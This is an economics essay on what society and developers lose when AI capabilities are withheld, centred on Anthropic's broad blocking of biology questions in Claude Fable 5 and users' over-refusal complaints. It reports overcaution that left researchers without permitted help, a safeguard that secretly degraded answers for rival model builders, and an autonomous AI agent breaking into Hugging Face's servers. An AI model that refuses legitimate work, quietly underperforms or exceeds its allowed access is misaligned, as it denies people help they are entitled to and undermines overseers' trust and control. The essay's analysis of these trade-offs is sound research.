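# The private and social cost of withholding AI capabilities

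## What is lost when a capability is withheld, and who loses it

A withheld capability is something an AI system can do, or could have been trained to do, that its developer does not offer to some or all users. For example, a company may train a model that can find flaws in software or design new molecules, then block those uses, restrict them to approved customers or keep the whole model in-house. Developers often do this because the same ability would help a criminal or a weapons programme. Many withheld capabilities are dual-use, meaning they have both beneficial and harmful uses, and the developer often cannot tell which a given customer intends.

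When a developer withholds an AI capability, it loses sales. Doctors, scientists, security staff and others lose a tool, and the people they would have helped lose that help. The size of the developer's loss is a poor guide to the size of everyone else's. For example, a developer that forgoes $40 million in profit may deprive the world of $250 million in value, or of $12 million.

### One blocked request

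In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The log of its actions contained more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first sent the log to leading commercial models through their providers' interfaces, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and exploit code. The team then analyzed the log on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI later linked the intrusion to its internal tests of hacking ability, which were run with reduced safeguards.

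The providers lost the fee for processing the log, which must have been small. Hugging Face was what economists might call a legitimate user, a person or organisation whose intended use would do no unlawful or serious harm. It lost the time it spent on the failed attempt and any advantage the blocked models would have had over GLM-5.2. Partners and customers whose data the intruder might have reached had no part in the transaction, but they remained exposed until the team worked out which credentials the intruder had touched. Hugging Face put no figure on the delay. It did note one benefit of using GLM-5.2 instead, which was that no attacker data or credentials left its own systems, and it said explicitly that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

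The damage stayed small because Hugging Face had a good substitute and the hardware to run it. Many organisations have neither. The developer of Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose parameters came out later that month, recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI), and Commey remarks that a "downloadable" model is still far from "usable" for anyone without such equipment. A regional hospital that faced the same attack and the same refusal could have lost much more, as could its patients, while the provider would have lost roughly the same fee.

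### Forms of withholding

Developers can withhold a capability as early as training. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator for which OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data. If a model never learns a capability, nobody can use it, whether they want to teach anatomy or harass someone.

More often, the capability exists but a filter blocks particular requests. DALL-E 2 at one time blocked a prompt for Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. A blocked harmless request is a false positive, and crude filters produce many of them.

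A milder way to withhold a capability is the fallback, which sends a blocked request to a less capable model. Anthropic uses one for its model Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a classifier, which is a smaller automated system, checks each request, and when it detects restricted biology, Opus 5, which is less capable in that field, answers instead. The user still gets an answer, so the loss is the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference may be close to nothing for a school question about cells and most of the value for drug design.

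This reasoning assumes that users know about the switch. At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that secretly weakened its answers to people building rival large language models. Silicon Canals reports Anthropic's estimate that it would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. A customer who does not know that an answer is worse has no reason to try another supplier, so the availability of substitutes does not reduce that customer's loss. After protests, Anthropic agreed to make the safeguard visible and said "We made the wrong tradeoff" in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026).

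Developers can also withhold a capability from some customers or until a later date. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can buy, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is available only to members of trusted access programmes, are the same model with different levels of safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. OpenAI delayed the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator it announced in 2019, by 264 days. Staged access combines the two methods by releasing a model to selected users first and to others later. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of such releases, attributes their benefit to the lead they give defenders, who get the new model while attackers stay one generation behind.

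Finally, a developer may withhold a model entirely. Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) that Anthropic had no plan to release an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its strongest line.

Who loses depends on how a capability is withheld. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, arguing that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed general access by weeks or months. Programmers could therefore use the model immediately, but biologists went without its help on almost all questions in their field.

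### Adding up the cost

Leaving harm aside for now, the social cost of withholding a capability is the total value a market produces with the capability on sale minus the total value it produces without it. Total value is the sum of the developer's profit, rival sellers' profit, consumer surplus (what a product is worth to its users beyond the price they pay) and spillovers (benefits to people who are neither buyer nor seller, such as patients helped by a later drug).

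Withholding normally lowers three of these amounts. It tends to raise the fourth, rivals' profit, because some customers move to them. Subtracting term by term gives

social cost = private cost + lost consumer surplus + lost spillovers − rivals' extra profit

Here the private cost is the profit the developer forgoes by withholding (revenue minus the expense of serving customers), before counting any liability it avoids. Blocking a heavy user on a flat subscription may therefore cost the developer very little, or even save it money. The cost rises if annoyed subscribers leave, and NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reported that some Fable 5 users were threatening to. A reputation for caution can reduce the cost. When Anthropic declined to put its Mythos model on general sale in April, Fortune (2026) wrote that the stance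 "could pay off in the long run" for a company reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public. If that gain were larger than the profit lost on sales, the private cost would be negative, and the developer would have a commercial reason to withhold even something harmless.

People tend to forget to subtract the rival's gain when they work out the social cost of withdrawing a tool. Suppose a tool is worth $100 a month to a subscriber, who pays $30 for it and costs the developer $10 to serve. The developer earns $20 and she has a surplus of $70. The developer then withdraws the tool, and she switches to a rival's, which is worth $90 to her and has the same price and running cost. The developer loses $20 a month, she loses $10 and the rival gains $20. The social cost is 20 + 10 − 20 = $10, which is the difference between what the two tools are worth to her. The developer's $20 goes to the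 rival, so it is not a loss to society. Economists call this kind of transfer business stealing.

If there were no rival, she would lose the whole $70 and the social cost would be $90. If the rival used its stronger position to charge her $5 more, her loss would grow to $15 and the rival's gain to $25. The social cost would still be $10, because a higher price only moves value from her to the rival as long as she still buys.

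Subtracting a foreign rival's profit in the last term is a judgement about whose gains count. A government that cares only about its own citizens would not subtract it, and so would calculate a higher cost of withholding than the identity gives.

Spillovers are the hardest amount to measure because nobody is charged for them. When a security researcher uses a model to repair a widely used program, everyone who runs the program benefits. Anderljung and Hazell point to a less obvious spillover. They note that academics who lose access to the leading models can no longer examine them for faults, and the public loses the findings. The spillover term, like consumer surplus, is net of substitutes. If the researcher makes the same repair a week later with another company's model, the program's users lose one week of protection.

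### Harm averted

The identity above leaves out the harm that withholding is meant to prevent. Harm averted is the expected harm that withholding prevents, after allowing for what misusers can get elsewhere, and it is the benefit to weigh against social cost. Society gains from withholding if harm averted exceeds social cost, and otherwise gains from release.

Subtracting the harm averted from the cost of withholding a capability, and reporting only the net figure, loses information. A measure that costs $250 million and prevents $250 million of harm nets out at zero, as does one that costs $2 million and prevents $2 million, but the first is a much better candidate for a more precise safeguard. The two estimates also rest on different kinds of evidence. Sales records and customer surveys can help estimate the cost, while estimates of harm averted depend on threat assessments and guesses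 about attacks that have not happened. Most importantly, the developer does not bear the same share of the cost as it would of the harm.

Anderljung and Hazell set out the social side of the comparison as a ratio, the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. It has two factors:

- the Value Ratio: (number of misuses ÷ number of uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a use)
- the Targetedness Ratio: (share of misuses caught ÷ share of uses caught by mistake) × (average effect on misuses ÷ average effect on uses)

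This product equals the harm a restriction prevents divided by the legitimate value it destroys, and a result above 1 favours the restriction. (Their verbal definition of targetedness inverts the fraction, putting lost use on top, but the product works only with the formula's version.) The ratio equals harm averted divided by social cost if each value is net of substitutes. A more precise filter that catches the same misuses with half the false positives would double the ratio.

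Anthropic counts a request blocked by Fable 5's biology filter as a false positive only if it falls outside the range the filter is meant to cover. A virologist's legitimate project falls inside that range, because the company blocks dual-use research on purpose. The company would therefore not count blocking her as an error, but her loss is still part of the social cost, and probably a larger part than a blocked homework question.

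The developer faces a different comparison. It will pay for some of the harm itself, through damages, penalties or lost trust, and that part is the developer's share of harm. Commey writes a laboratory's objective as

U = π − χJ

where π is profit under a given release policy, J is the resulting harm (discounted, so that later harm counts for less) and χ is the fraction of the harm that the laboratory bears. A laboratory with this objective withholds when χ times the harm averted is larger than the private cost. Lost consumer surplus and lost spillovers appear nowhere in the formula.

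Nobody outside the companies knows χ, and the companies may not know it either. Anthropic concedes in its IPO filing that people could sue it over harm from its models (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, 2026). It also warns that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 2026). The second warning implies that χ is below 1 even for reputation, because some of the trust a careless developer destroys is trust in its competitors.

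### Two invented developers

The following figures are invented and are in millions of dollars. Developer A withholds a capability that has no substitute, while Developer B withholds one that several rivals sell in nearly the same form.

| | A: no substitute | B: close substitutes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Private cost | 40 | 40 |
| Lost consumer surplus | 150 | 5 |
| Lost spillovers | 60 | 2 |
| Rivals' extra profit | 0 | 35 |
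| Social cost | 250 | 12 |
| Harm averted | 150 | 30 |
| Developer's share of harm | 60 | 10 |

Developer A would lose 40 in profit by withholding a capability and would have to pay 60 for harm if it released it, so it withholds. Society gives up 250 to avoid 150 of harm, which leaves it 100 worse off. Developer B would also lose 40 by withholding but would have to pay only 10 for harm, so it releases. Society would have given up 12 and avoided 30 of harm if B had withheld, so the release leaves it 18 worse off. The lost profit is the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own whether withholding is better for society.

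Both developers know every number in the table, so their errors differ from the one Anthropic acknowledges in its filing. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026), the company says it cannot guarantee that it will correctly identify which capabilities to restrict. Better testing would help with that problem, but it would not correct A's or B's error.

A firm's incentive to withhold differs from society's when its share of the cost of withholding differs from its share of the harm from release. A bears 40 of the 250 in social cost (16 per cent) but 60 of the 150 in harm (40 per cent), so it is too cautious. If those shares stay fixed as the harm varies, A withholds whenever the harm averted exceeds 100, whereas society wants it to withhold only above 250. B is not cautious enough. Its private cost of 40 is more than three times the social cost of 12, because 35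 of the 40 would move to rivals, and it bears only a third of the harm. B therefore withholds only when the harm averted exceeds 120, although society would want it to withhold above 12.

A developer can therefore decide well without bearing all the consequences of its decision. If it bore 16 per cent of the social cost of withholding a capability and 16 per cent of the harm from releasing it, it would make the right choice every time. How far real developers are from bearing equal shares depends partly on how much of a technology's value its maker keeps, which economists have tried to estimate, and partly on the law of damages, which could correct A or B if damages were set at the right level.

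Commey also argues that laboratories can restrict too much or too little, though for somewhat different reasons. In his account, a laboratory that sells controlled access keeps its subscription revenue, usage data and hold over customers, so withholding can be profitable, which makes its private cost negative. The laboratory may then restrict a model more than society would like because it ignores the defensive work outsiders would have done with it. Another laboratory may give its model away too freely, to set a technical standard or undercut a competitor's product, while strangers are harmed by misuse.

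Theory does not settle which error is more common. Commey ranked four release policies, from controlled access to minimally restricted open weights, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Controlled access was best for society in 18.3 per cent of them. That figure fell to 7.7 per cent when he narrowed the ranges of the assumptions and rose to 32.3 per cent when he widened them. Commey notes that these percentages are not probabilities. They mostly show how much the ranking depends on the assumptions.

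### What substitutes change

Substitutes move profit between companies, but they also reduce both the social cost of withholding a capability, because legitimate users can go elsewhere, and the harm averted, because misusers can too. A developer that says "others sell this anyway" is therefore giving a reason to expect that restraint would have little social cost and would also achieve little. There is a case for restraint in Example B only because the substitutes serve honest customers better than dishonest ones, as they might if rivals screened their buyers well. If misusers could get the same capability from a rival, so that the harm averted fell from 30 to, say, 5, B would be right to release.

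Who loses more from withholding depends on who finds a substitute sooner. Commey models the wait as random, with a constant chance of success at each moment, so the fraction of a group still without a substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where λ is the group's rate of acquisition. In his baseline, well-resourced attackers have a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders 0.70, which means average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year of withholding, 39 per cent of these attackers would still lack the capability, compared with 50 per cent of defenders, so withholding holds defenders back for longer in this case. But the rates are illustrative, and he also gives a case with the opposite result. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release would add about 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders.

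Casual misusers will not steal a model or build one, so almost none of them would get a withheld capability another way, and withholding it prevents almost all of their misuse. Stopping them may well account for much of the harm averted, even where a restriction does little to hinder a foreign intelligence service.

The UK's AI Security Institute has roughly measured how quickly substitutes arrive in one field, hacking. Its July 2026 figures, which Commey cites, show that leading open-weight models matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier; tests between January and September 2025 had put the lag at six to ten months. If that holds, both the losses and the benefits from withholding a hacking capability fade within a year. However, the lag is the time between releases, and doesn't include the time a hospital or a criminal gang needs to put a downloaded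 model to work. Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that his model requires, including how often providers' controls block legitimate defensive work and how long a defender waits for an exemption.

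## How much of a technology's value its developer keeps

In the invented example, Developer A bore 16 per cent of the social cost of withholding its capability. Estimates for real innovation range from about 3 per cent for technology in general to about 24 per cent for research by American companies. These are averages over whole economies or industries, but a developer that withholds a single feature that several rivals also sell can lose more than society does.

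### Innovation in general

The economist William Nordhaus used the term "Schumpeterian profits" for the profits a firm makes by keeping some of the returns from its own innovations. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), he compared these profits with the total gains from technological advance in the United States since the late 1940s. Innovators captured only around 3 per cent of the gains, according to the summary in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2026). A revised version, *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005), added estimates for major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

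Some simplified arithmetic shows how the share can be so low. Suppose an innovation saves the economy the same amount every year forever. Its inventor at first keeps a fraction a of the saving, but imitators erode that fraction at a rate of δ a year. If r is the discount rate, the inventor's share of the total value is

a × r ÷ (r + δ)

An inventor who starts with 20 per cent of the saving, and whose share then shrinks by 20 per cent a year, keeps 4 per cent of the total at a discount rate of 5 per cent. Most of the value goes to people who buy the product cheaply, years after imitators arrive.

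Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, worked from the output of the whole economy. They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes with exactly the same projects. It saves a year of research spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late. The benefit per dollar of research is therefore

(g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y)

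where g is the yearly growth in output per person, r is the discount rate and x ÷ y is the fraction of GDP that goes to research and development (R&D). For the United States, g is about 1.8 per cent and x ÷ y about 2.7 per cent. With a discount rate of 5 per cent, a dollar of R&D returns about $13. Sales that move from one firm to another cancel out, because GDP adds up the output of all firms, and failed projects count as costs.

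This baseline attributes all growth in output per person to R&D, which is generous. Jones and Summers lower the estimate to allow for slow adoption, investment in new equipment and what workers learn on the job. They also give reasons to raise it, such as better health and benefits to other countries, which American GDP mostly leaves out. *Fact of the Week* (2021), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, gives their estimate of the return as $5 per dollar. If firms only broke even on R&D, they would keep about 8 per cent of a $13 return and 20 per cent of a $5 one. These shares are rough because governments pay for some of the R&D.

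Neither approach shows how much of a firm's profit comes at its competitors' expense. This is hard to measure because a firm's research can both help and hurt its competitors. A chipmaker's discovery may teach a competitor's engineers something useful, while its better chip takes that competitor's customers.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found a way to separate the two effects in 2013, and Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended it to 1,985 American firms with data up to 2015. They measured how close each pair of firms was in technology by the overlap in their patents, and how close the pair was in the market by the overlap in their sales. The effects can be separated because some pairs use similar technology but sell different products, while others compete for the same customers with different technology. Research by a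 technological neighbour tended to raise a firm's productivity, while research by a competitor tended to lower its market value. Lucking and colleagues also used differences in R&D tax credits to check that the research caused these changes, since a boom in a field could raise both research and productivity.

They then calculated the return on an extra dollar of R&D. Their formulas multiply each estimated effect by 2.345, the median ratio of a firm's output to its accumulated R&D. The contributions, in percentage points, come to:

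| | Private return | Social return |
|---|---:|---:|
| Firm's own productivity (2.345 × 0.015) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Business taken from rivals (2.345 × 0.043) | 10.1 | – |
| Productivity of other firms (2.345 × 0.231) | – | 54.2 |
| Total | 13.6 | 57.7 |

In the newer estimate, the private return is a little under a quarter of the social return, and almost three quarters of that private return is business taken from rivals. In the 2013 paper, which covered 705 firms with data up to 2001, the private return was 20.7 per cent and the social return was 55.0 per cent. A firm can therefore capture much less than society gains from its research, even though most of what it captures is not a gain to society.

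The calculation assumes that all firms are the same size and equally connected to one another. It also assumes that half of the fall in a rival's market value comes from lost output and half from lower prices. Because it counts output, it leaves out most of what a product is worth to its users beyond the price. Innovation Growth Lab's review, *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), found little consensus on how large the social benefits of R&D are. Still, all three lines of work put the social return well above the private one.

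### What users say AI is worth to them

Economists have tried to measure the consumer surplus from generative AI directly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for a month in exchange for a sum of money, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

Plotting the fraction of people who refuse each sum gives a demand curve. If 40 per cent refuse $100, then 40 per cent value a month's access at more than $100. The area under the curve, up to $500, is the average value per user. This value is already net of the subscription fee, because someone who gives up a tool also stops paying for it.

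In March 2026 the average value per user was $124.50 a month. Brynjolfsson and colleagues multiplied this by 115 million adult users and 12 months to get a consumer surplus of $172 billion a year, up from $116 billion in July 2025. Nguyen's update in *What is generative AI worth?* gives $183 billion for July 2026. The growth since March came from new users, as the average value per user fell slightly.

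*Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, by Collis, gives an earlier estimate of $97 billion for the 2024 surplus. The companies' American revenue was about $7 billion, so they received about 7 per cent of the combined amount. For 2025, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite $14.2 billion in worldwide consumer revenue for four large providers, which would be about 11 per cent when set against the July 2025 surplus. That share is inflated by comparing worldwide revenue with American surplus, but it also leaves out sales to businesses, and almost half of the people surveyed in 2026 used AI for work. The private cost of withholding is lost profit, which is smaller than revenue.

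The answers were hypothetical, since nobody had to give up anything. People often overstate values in such surveys, but Collis reports that for Facebook the values were 3.5 times higher when the offer was real. The $500 limit also lowers the average, because 12 per cent of users refused even $500. The surplus could easily be larger than the estimate, though the Facebook multiple may not hold for AI.

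A larger problem is that the survey question was about losing every AI tool at once, whereas users can still turn to other developers when one withholds a feature. The people surveyed used 2.6 products on average, and there was no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. If so, losing one would cost that user a small part of the $124.50.

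### Sales taken from rivals

Business stealing matters more when the users' loss is smaller. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, study markets where a firm must pay a set-up cost to enter. They show that entry is worth more to the entrant than to society if it causes existing firms to cut their output. The entrant counts all of its sales as a gain, including those its competitors used to make at a profit. The market therefore tends to attract too many firms when they all sell the same product.

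The same reasoning applies in reverse to a developer that withdraws a capability. Take an invented market of 100,000 potential users whose valuations of the capability run evenly from $100 a month down to nothing, and suppose it costs nothing to serve them. A lone seller would charge $50, sell to half of them and earn $2.5 million a month. With more sellers, a standard model in which each chooses how much to supply gives the following results, in millions of dollars a month:

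| Sellers before one withholds | Private cost | Social cost | Private cost as share of social cost |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 67% |
| 2 | 1.11 | 0.69 | 160% |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.24 | 257% |

If one of two equal sellers withholds, it loses $1.11 million, and users lose $0.97 million because the price rises from $33 to $50. The remaining seller gains $1.39 million. The social cost is therefore 1.11 + 0.97 − 1.39 = $0.69 million, so one equal competitor is enough to make the developer's loss larger than society's.

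Identical products are an extreme assumption. If the sellers' models differ, some users will have a strong reason to prefer the one that disappears, and the social cost rises. Mankiw and Whinston also examine product diversity, which works against excessive entry because a new firm doesn't capture all the value of the variety it adds. The table also leaves out spillovers. If the withdrawn capability had been helping patients or the users of repaired software, and the substitute helped them less, the social cost could again exceed the private cost.

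Researchers can measure how much business moves between sellers. *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting* used data from 135 American cities to estimate how total listening and revenue change with the number of stations. If total listening barely rises when a station opens, most of its audience came from other stations. A similar test would compare total use of AI for, say, biology before and after one developer blocked that use. If the total hardly fell, most of the developer's lost sales went to rivals.

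### Specialists and the marginal buyer

Michael Spence described a different reason for private and social value to diverge in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975). A seller that charges everyone the same price can raise that price only as far as the marginal buyer will tolerate, the marginal buyer being the customer who is closest to leaving. For a fixed number of buyers, and before the cost of making an improvement:

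- the seller's gain = number of buyers × value of the improvement to the marginal buyer
- society's gain = number of buyers × value of the improvement to the average buyer

If the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal buyer does, the seller has too little reason to provide it. Conversely, a novelty that appeals mostly to people who are undecided about subscribing may be worth more to the seller than to society.

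A capability that a few specialists value highly is a severe case of the first kind. Suppose an AI developer has 100,000 subscribers who pay $20 a month, and 2,000 of them are biologists for whom its help with biology is worth an extra $200 a month. That help is worth an average of $4 a month per subscriber, but nothing to the marginal subscriber, who never asks about biology. If the developer blocks the subject, the marginal subscriber stays, and so do the biologists, as long as the tool's help with writing and programming is still worth $20 a month to them. The developer's revenue does not change, but the biologists lose help worth $400,000 a month.

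Some biologists would probably cancel, but even if half did, the developer would lose $20,000 a month, about 5 per cent of the social cost. A biologist's complaint may therefore be better evidence of the social cost than the cancellation figures are.

The gap depends on how the developer charges. If it sold the biology capability as a separate plan for $150 a month and all 2,000 biologists bought it, withholding the capability would cost the developer $300,000 a month and the biologists $100,000, so the developer would bear 75 per cent of the combined loss. A specialist access programme with its own price can give a developer a much stronger commercial reason to serve specialists than a general subscription does. Charging by the amount of text processed has a weaker effect, because it brings in more money only when the valuable questions are also long.

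Surveys of AI users suggest that valuations vary a great deal. The median user in March 2026 would have given up AI for about $11 a month, less than a tenth of the average. Regular users had median valuations $36.90 higher than infrequent ones, after allowing for other differences. The surveys show that a few users account for much of the value, and when that is so, a developer charging a flat price fails to capture most of it. The surveys did not cover particular professional capabilities, so they can't show how much a virologist or a security researcher would lose.

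### From the average to one withheld feature

Applying the 3 per cent figure directly would usually overstate what the world loses when a developer withholds a feature. It implies that a developer which forgoes $3 million costs the world $100 million. But most of the value in Nordhaus's total comes after imitators have driven the price down, and if rivals will build the feature anyway, withholding it doesn't destroy that later value.

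Suppose the developer in the invented market of 100,000 users is the only seller for six months, after which several rivals match the feature and competition drives the price down to cost. During those six months the developer earns $15 million and users gain $7.5 million. From then on users gain $60 million a year, which is worth about $1.2 billion today at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The developer therefore keeps just over 1 per cent of the feature's lifetime value. But if it withholds the feature and the rivals still arrive on the same date, society loses only the first six months of value, or $22.5 million, and the developer bears two thirds of that loss.

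In this example, a four-month lag, the lower end of the UK AI Security Institute's latest range for hacking, would mean a private cost of $10 million and a social cost of $15 million. A seven-month lag, the upper end, would mean about $17.5 million and $26 million. A shorter lag reduces both costs in proportion, so the developer's share stays at two thirds. The lag may be quite different in biology, voice cloning and other fields.

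This result assumes that rivals arrive on the same date whether or not the developer withholds the product. Withholding might delay them if they would have learned from the released product, by studying its answers or seeing that customers wanted it. If it delayed them by six months, society would lose a further $30 million and the developer would lose nothing more, so the developer's share would fall to 29 per cent. The spillovers that Lucking and colleagues measured are partly of this kind, since firms learn from each other's research. But a developer that trains a model and then blocks some of its uses may still publish its methods, and its staff may still move to other companies. Much of the knowledge can therefore spread while the feature is withheld, so the four-to-one ratio for R&D does not apply here either.

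A rival may also be able to match a feature but unwilling to sell it. If the leading developers all block the same biology questions, a biologist gains nothing when a second closed model catches up. She has to wait for a company that will answer them, or for an open-weight model she can run herself, and that may take much longer.

The developer's share of the social cost can therefore be anywhere from almost nothing to well over 100 per cent. It is likely to be lowest for a specialist capability that is sold within a flat subscription, has no good substitute and greatly benefits third parties, and highest for a popular feature that several companies sell in much the same form. Estimating the share in a real case requires knowing who used the capability, how they paid for it and how soon they could get it elsewhere.

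## Biology questions blocked on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it blocked almost all questions about biology. In August it unblocked most everyday questions, but not those for professional research. Help with professional biology research looks like the kind of specialist capability that a developer can withhold while bearing very little of the social cost. Nobody has published the figures that would confirm this, although some must exist in Anthropic's records.

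### Why Anthropic blocked so much

With earlier models, Anthropic blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it doubted this was still enough, because it was concerned that well-resourced groups were seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

One of its tests involved adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. Several models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell in unpublished designs from Dyno Therapeutics. Models of Fable 5's class did better than AI systems built specifically for proteins, even though Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Gene therapy companies would pay for that skill, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

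Anthropic writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, to separate permitted biology from restricted biology, and trains the filter's classifier on examples based on those rules. Flagged requests went to Opus 4.8 at launch and to Opus 5 by August.

No classifier separates dual-use questions from harmless ones perfectly, so Anthropic adds a safety margin by also blocking some questions that are very likely harmless. A wide margin makes it harder to disguise a dangerous request as an innocent one, but it produces more false positives. At launch, the margin covered nearly all of biology. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quoted one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made".

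Anthropic's defence is that the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. This is a good defence if the early launch did not slow down work on the classifier. A delay would have made programmers wait for Fable 5 without helping biologists, who would have been using Opus 4.8 in June either way.

Anthropic could also have had a way to verify biologists ready at launch, and the defence is weaker against that option. Anthropic said in June that some biomedical researchers and companies would be able to join an access programme "in the coming weeks". By September it had enrolled its first participants and expected to open enrolment to scientists soon. An export-control order that took the model offline for part of the summer may account for some of the delay. Even so, most professional biologists were still waiting for access after the model had resumed answering students'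 questions.

### How many requests the filter affected

The often repeated figure of 5 per cent comes from the launch announcement, in which Anthropic wrote that the safeguards triggered in less than 5 per cent of sessions on average, and that in its early data more than 95 per cent of sessions involved no fallback. The figure covers the filters for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). Anthropic gave no separate figure for biology.

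A filter that interrupts a small share of sessions can still cause a large loss for a few people. If biologists accounted for 2 per cent of sessions and the filter interrupted all of those sessions, the overall rate would still be 2 per cent. The share of sessions interrupted also leaves out people who didn't ask because they had heard about the block.

On 7 August, Anthropic said that in its testing the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks across its products by about 85 per cent. In September, it described the same improvement as an 85 per cent drop in how often the safeguards fired on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The September description is narrower because it leaves out research questions.

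The difference matters for estimating who was affected. If total fallbacks fell by 85 per cent while research questions stayed blocked, research questions made up at most 15 per cent of fallbacks at launch, assuming the mix of questions in the tests resembled real use. If only fallbacks on elementary questions fell by 85 per cent, research questions could have made up any share. Either way, the figure counts requests, so a question about a blood test result counts the same as one about designing an antibody.

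### What professional biologists still lack

After the update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that this left the model unusable for professional biology research and drug development. It gave captopril as an example of how hard it is to tell beneficial work from harmful work. Scientists developed this drug for high blood pressure by isolating components of snake venom, which could also look like the start of a poisoning.

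How much biologists lose depends on how much worse the Opus answer is. Anthropic's own experiments suggest that the blocked model's underlying capability in drug and protein design is impressive. Anthropic's protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with some safeguards removed. Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, designed proteins to bind to 12 targets, and nearly half of the designs worked in outside laboratories, compared with 10 to 15 per cent typically in the field.

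These results compare the model with other methods, but a blocked user gets Opus. In the most relevant launch result, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80 per cent of the time in blinded comparisons. That measures how often they preferred Mythos 5's hypotheses, but not how much better those hypotheses were. A later comparison suggests a small gap on one task, designing protein binders. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1 per cent on a test of this task, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6 per cent with its safeguards off.

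Ordinary customers use Opus with its safeguards on, so they may lose much more than 2.5 points. A virologist's question could be blocked by Fable 5's filter, go to Opus and be blocked there too. She would then lose the full value of the help unless she found it elsewhere.

Anthropic's remedy is the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers vetted professionals Claude models with safeguards better suited to biological research. Anthropic worked with the US government to develop access to Mythos 5.1 under the programme. It initially offered the model only to a set of American organisations, but planned to include international partners. The programme reduces the social cost only for those already admitted.

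Anthropic's prices suggest that it earns little extra from giving biologists access. At launch it charged the same for Mythos 5 as for Fable 5, $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million of output (a token is a short piece of text). A verified biologist would therefore pay the same rate as a programmer, even if the answer were worth thousands of dollars to her. In June, subscribers had two weeks of Fable 5 at no extra charge. Anthropic lost no subscription revenue from a blocked question during those weeks unless the subscriber left.

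Anthropic also does its own biology research. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports that the company has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and earlier bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. If Anthropic developed treatments with a capability that outside biologists lacked, it could capture some of that capability's value itself, which would lower its private cost of withholding it. There is no evidence that this influenced the filter, and Anthropic says it wants researchers to have access.

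### What users reported

Most of the detailed complaints come from users of OpenAI's models, which also block some biology requests. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, the user csernab wrote that ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, had become much less useful for bioinformatics since GPT-5.6. The blocks affected debugging, literature searches and summaries of results. The user received a message that eligible researchers could apply for Trusted Access, OpenAI's verification scheme, but access seemed to be limited to the United States or hard for individuals to get.

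Other scientists described similar problems in another thread, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*. A bioinformatics academic, apparently in Brazil, left Codex working overnight before an August deadline and found that it had stopped with the same message. A virologist in Taiwan had asked whether the acidity inside cells changes during enterovirus infection. The virologist's university had no institutional account through which to apply and no budget for one.

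An immunology PhD student in the United States, whose department pays for OpenAI's most expensive individual plan, wrote that the restrictions limited half of their work. The student proposed checking individuals yearly, using their identity documents, transcripts, grant applications and publications. Another researcher could not get a finished manuscript proofread.

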